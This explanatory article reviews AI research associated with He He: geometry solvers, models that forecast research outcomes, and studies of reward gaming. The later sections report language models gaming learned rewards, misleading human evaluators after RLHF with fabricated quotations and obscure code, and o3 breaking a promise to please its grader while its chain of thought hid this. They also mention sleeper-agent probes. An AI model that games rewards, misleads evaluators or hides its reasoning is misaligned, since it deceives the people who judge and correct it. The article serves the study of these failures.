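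A simple case is proving that a triangle with two equal sides, AB and AC, has equal angles at B and C. The engine cannot prove this from the three corners alone. The language model adds D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then show that triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides, so the angles are equal. On harder problems, the two programs take turns until they find a proof or reach a limit.

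Few human proofs exist in a form that a computer can read, so Trinh, Wu and colleagues made their own in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024). They generated nearly a billion random diagrams, had the engine deduce everything it could from each one, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. Some proofs used points that were not in the conclusion, and the language model learned from these proofs which points to add. The process produced 100 million distinct theorems, about 9% of which needed extra points.

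The test consisted of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AlphaGeometry solved 25, close to the average for a gold medallist on the same problems. The engine solved 14 on its own and 18 with hand-written rules for adding points. The previous best result reported in the paper was 10, from an algebraic technique known as Wu's method.

Other researchers soon questioned that comparison. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) built a purely symbolic system around Wu's method that solved only four fewer problems than AlphaGeometry. The two methods together solved 27 of the 30 problems. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reported a system that solved 28 with better hand-written rules and 25 by adding points at random.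 AlphaGeometry was a large advance when it appeared, but these results suggest that a language model is not essential for most of the problems.

AlphaGeometry's successor, described in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025), solved 84% of the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54% for the original. Part of the gain came from a richer formal language, which could express 88% of the problems instead of 66%. The new version also ran several searches at once and shared results between them. It handled the geometry problem for a Google DeepMind system that reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 olympiad.

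### Predicting which research ideas will work

Testing an idea in AI research may take weeks. In June 2025, a team led by Jiaxin Wen examined whether language models could predict the result without running the experiment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), the team gave the models descriptions of two competing methods and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks, or standard tests.

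They took the pairs from conference papers that compared both methods directly, and counted the method that did better on more of the benchmarks as the winner. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 older pairs and tested it on 1,585 others. Each test pair included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. The system could also search for and summarise earlier papers. It answered each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and scored only if it was right both times.

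The system was right on 77% of the test pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which the team described as no better than guessing. That may be slightly harsh, because an answer counted only if it was right in both orders. A program that chose at random each time would manage this only 25% of the time, although one that kept the same guess in both orders would average 50%.

The comparison with people was much smaller. Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing judged 45 pairs, with five people voting on each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The human score rose to 27 when the team counted only the researcher who had done best on each topic. The team picked these researchers after seeing the results, which favoured the humans, but the system's lead of two pairs is too small to show that it is better than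 the best experts.

Published papers also tend to report new methods that beat old ones, so a program might learn to prefer whichever idea is newer. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same when the older idea won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead the system either. They then had a language model propose other shortcuts and kept 289 for testing. Average accuracy was 81.3% when a shortcut pointed to the right answer and 68.5% when it did not. The system therefore did not depend on any one of these cues, but the team could not rule out some reliance on spurious features.

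The strictest test used 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, about half of them written by AI. Researchers had already carried out the experiments, which took an average of 103 hours per idea. The system was right on 21 pairs, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) supports the main finding on a similar task. Its small fine-tuned models matched or beat leading general-purpose models at comparing ideas. Both papers propose using such predictions as a reward for AI systems that generate research ideas. That would be a harder test of the predictor than these evaluations were, because a system trained to score well on its predictions could learn to produce ideas that look promising but do not work.

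## How training on human approval can teach models to mislead

A program that predicts which research ideas will work could serve as a learned reward. Developers would train it to imitate human ratings or experimental results, then train a second program to earn high scores from it. Richard Yuanzhe Pang, then He's doctoral student, led a study of how this can fail. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) identified three causes. In each case, the reward did well on ordinary test data but still ruined the program trained on it.

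### Three ways a learned reward goes wrong

A learned reward is accurate mainly on text that resembles the examples people rated. Reinforcement learning keeps shifting the model's text towards whatever scores highly, including text the reward overrates.

Some mistakes come from the people who rate the examples. The team showed this with Sudoku, because a computer can check every grid. A program received the first 36 to 80 numbers of a grid and had to fill in the rest, and its reward came from a classifier trained on a million grids. The team deliberately labelled 500 invalid training grids as valid and made these the only ones that ended in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test grids, but it accepted all 1,000 of the invalid grids ending in 7 that it was tested on. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the program's grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. A program that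 imitated the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, succeeded 74.7% of the time.

Accurate ratings can also mislead a model if they contain a spurious correlation. Experts had marked the errors in a set of Chinese-to-English translations, and 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") happened to be error-free. A translation program rewarded word by word learned to put ellipses in more than three quarters of its output. In another run, it overused the word "conduct" and wrote that 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" about the Zika virus. Its BLEU score never rose above 21.0, compared with 23.1 for ordinary training.

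The third cause is a gap in the rated examples. One summarisation program was rewarded for faithfulness, but the shortest summary in the rated examples was seven tokens long. The program learned to write summaries of one or two tokens more than 90% of the time. Summaries that short can hardly contradict their source, and no rating had marked one as bad.

A common remedy is to penalise the program for moving too far from its starting point. Training then tries to raise the average value of

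R(x, y) − β · [log π(y|x) − log p(y|x)]

Here x is the input, y is the output and R(x, y) is the reward. π(y|x) is the probability the program now gives that output, and p(y|x) is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning. Making an output ten times as likely subtracts about 2.3 × β from its reward. A large β prevents some bad behaviour but also limits real improvement. In one translation experiment, the output grew more repetitive even with a large β.

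Another remedy is to keep collecting human ratings of the program's latest output and use them to correct the reward. Pang and his co-authors considered this effective where money allowed. But it relies on people noticing what is wrong. They mentioned an earlier suggestion that robots could learn to fool human evaluators, and wrote that it was unclear what the equivalent would be for text.

### Correctness, judgment and the training reward

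Two years later, a team led by Jiaxin Wen of Tsinghua University tested for such an equivalent in RLHF. The method has three steps. People rate a language model's outputs, a second program called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise the predicted rating. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguished three rewards that are easy to confuse:

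- True correctness is what developers want. Finding it may take several experts with no time limit.
- Human judgment is what developers usually measure. It comes from individuals with limited time, who may overlook small errors or trust a confident tone.
- The training proxy is a cheap automatic imitation of human judgment, and it is the only one of the three that RLHF raises directly.

Wen's team expected the reward model to reproduce the weaknesses of human evaluators. If evaluators are swayed by confident rhetoric, the reward model learns to score rhetoric highly, and the language model learns to write it. The resulting text can mislead people, which makes it worse than a page of stray ellipses that anyone would reject at a glance. Earlier researchers had produced misleading models on purpose, for example by telling them to deceive. Wen's team wanted to know whether the behaviour would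 appear without anyone encouraging it.

They used two models, each with about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Llama 2 answered questions from QuALITY, the set of long texts that He had helped build. The team reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. DeepSeek-Coder wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a collection with an average of 34 automatic tests per problem.

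For reading, the team tried two training proxies. A task-specific one imitated human ratings of arguments about such texts. A general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbots' replies. For programming, the team had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so the team rewarded the model for passing the two easiest APPS tests. This proxy agreed with human evaluators (correlation 0.59) almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.63).

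People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. For the reading task, the team hired 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They could consult the text but had three minutes per question, enough to read perhaps a fifth of a typical QuALITY text. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, never saw the same question twice, and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

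### What the evaluators accepted

RLHF raised approval in all three experiments, but correctness barely improved. The false positive rate in the last column is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. The team calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and training proxy | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
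|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first experiment, evaluators accepted about 41 of every 100 wrong answers before RLHF and about 65 afterwards. Each question had two options, so their overall error rate of 58.5% was worse than random guessing.

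One question was about what would happen if funds were redirected towards open-access journals, which are free to read. Both before and after RLHF, the model wrongly answered that publishers would receive more money. It first supported this with a loose argument about how publishers might use their savings, but after RLHF it gave long quotations with named researchers, dates and sums in billions of dollars, which Wen and colleagues classed as fabricated. The sums were also for gains to national economies, so they would not show that publishers earn more even if they were accurate. The evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

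The programs misled people in a different way. After RLHF, the incorrect ones had more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied on their own tests instead of reading the code. One program passed all four tests its evaluator wrote, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but the program passed only 26.8% of the tests in APPS.

Error rates rose for most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones. The share was 71% and 76% in the two reading experiments and 90% in the programming one, though the programming result only just reached statistical significance. Carelessness does not explain the increase, since the students spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF, and the readers used their full three minutes for both versions.

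The team also trained models on true correctness. In a smaller human evaluation with 160 questions, correctness improved, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than with the proxies. This suggests that flaws in the proxies, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused most of the misleading behaviour.

Finally, the team tried to catch wrong programs with a probe of the model's internal activity. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared. On the model trained with RLHF, even an improved version did little better than guessing. The difference may be that a sleeper agent needs some internal record of its trigger, while a model that has made a mistake may have no internal record that its answer is wrong.

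Wen and his co-authors acknowledged that they had studied only two tasks and had not compared evaluators of different abilities. They also asked evaluators only whether an output was right or wrong. Evaluators who give more detailed feedback, such as comments on individual steps, might be harder to fool.

### Criticism of the training set-up

The main challenge to the study came from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had first meant to build on it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, they examined the study's code and argued that serious faults in the training set-up may have caused much of the effect. They accepted that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, but disputed that the experiment showed this happening under standard RLHF.

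The fault that Chandna and colleagues considered most serious affected the reading task. The training code kept only about the first 480 tokens of each QuALITY text, less than a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare the full and shortened texts, and it classified 88.6% of the shortened training texts as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. The reward model did not receive the text at all, so it could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The language model usually could not either, so training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded. The starting model from the published code answered "B" 88.5% of the time, whatever the question.

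They then reran the experiment that used the general proxy. With the original settings, reward again rose without a rise in accuracy. Next, they gave both programs the full text, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, according to Chandna and colleagues, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

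The rerun covered only one of the three experiments and included no human evaluators, so it did not measure whether the improved model still misled people when it was wrong. The critics' explanation also does not fully fit their own results. When they shortened the texts again but kept the newer model and the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, yet the reward hacking did not return. They counted reward hacking only if accuracy fell while reward rose. That definition excludes a model that earns more reward while its accuracy stays flat, which is the pattern the 2024 study reported.

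The critics found less wrong with the programming task. Its code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited the length of the model's programs, which might have encouraged dense code. But they wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the result.

The study's authors replied in the critics' post. They said they had meant the reward models to be flawed but had never instructed a model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They explained that withholding the text imitated evaluators who have no time to check a long article, and that many companies also shorten texts during training because they cannot afford to use the full versions. They stood by their description of the deception as unintended, but conceded that "intentionality is a spectrum" and that others might draw the line elsewhere.

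The reply gives a reason for the design, but the paper had called its training standard without mentioning that the model rarely received enough of the text to answer. The human results are still valid measurements, since real evaluators did accept more wrong answers. But the reading results show what can happen when neither the model nor its reward has access to the facts, and provide little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The programming result is stronger evidence, because the model received most problems in full and the false positive rate still rose by 18 points.

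### Later evidence from larger models

Both models in the 2024 study were small even for their time. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a related tendency in o3, a far more capable OpenAI model. They worked at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and had access to versions of o3 without safety training, from different stages of its reinforcement learning. They studied graders, the automatic programs that score a model's work, and did not test whether the model could fool people.

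A model that does what its developers intend behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained one copy of the model on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents stating the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that the models could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

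An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For a version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 coding tests, later versions also more often followed the programming style the grader was said to reward, even when users or developers wanted something else. The trend was stronger on some tests than on others. The released o3 also had safety training that these versions lacked.

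This supports part of the argument in the 2024 study. Reinforcement learning made a much stronger model, tested without the shortened texts, more strongly influenced by what it had learned its grader rewards. The result does not show how often RLHF produces answers that fool human evaluators. Measuring that would require another study with people.

Højmark and colleagues also found that o3's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, does not always show when it is acting to please the grader. In tests designed to reveal this behavior, the two versions discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of cases but acted to please it in 39% to 42%. He's group had already been looking for signs of reward hacking that do not depend on a model's stated reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating*, introduced TRACE, which flags reward hacking by how little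 reasoning a model needs to earn its reward.

### Public statements on risk and automated research

He He has written little for the public about what these findings mean for the future of AI. MATS, where she is a mentor, describes her as interested in how large language models work and in the "potential risks of this technology". The later version of her MATS page also lists "Misalignment Science" among her areas. When the 2024 study came out, she summarized it on X as showing that a model trained with RLHF "excels at impressing humans, not the actual tasks".

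She has said more about AI as a research tool. When she introduced the study on predicting research outcomes in June 2025, she wrote that "verification speed" holds back the automation of AI research, because experiments take time to run. She added that language models "appear to have better research intuition than human researchers", which is a generous reading of a comparison on 45 pairs of ideas. In her March 2026 article about Codex, she wrote about the same subject from her own experience.

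She has made no known public statement on the probability of human extinction from AI or on how governments should regulate AI. Her answer to the Future of Life Institute comes closest.
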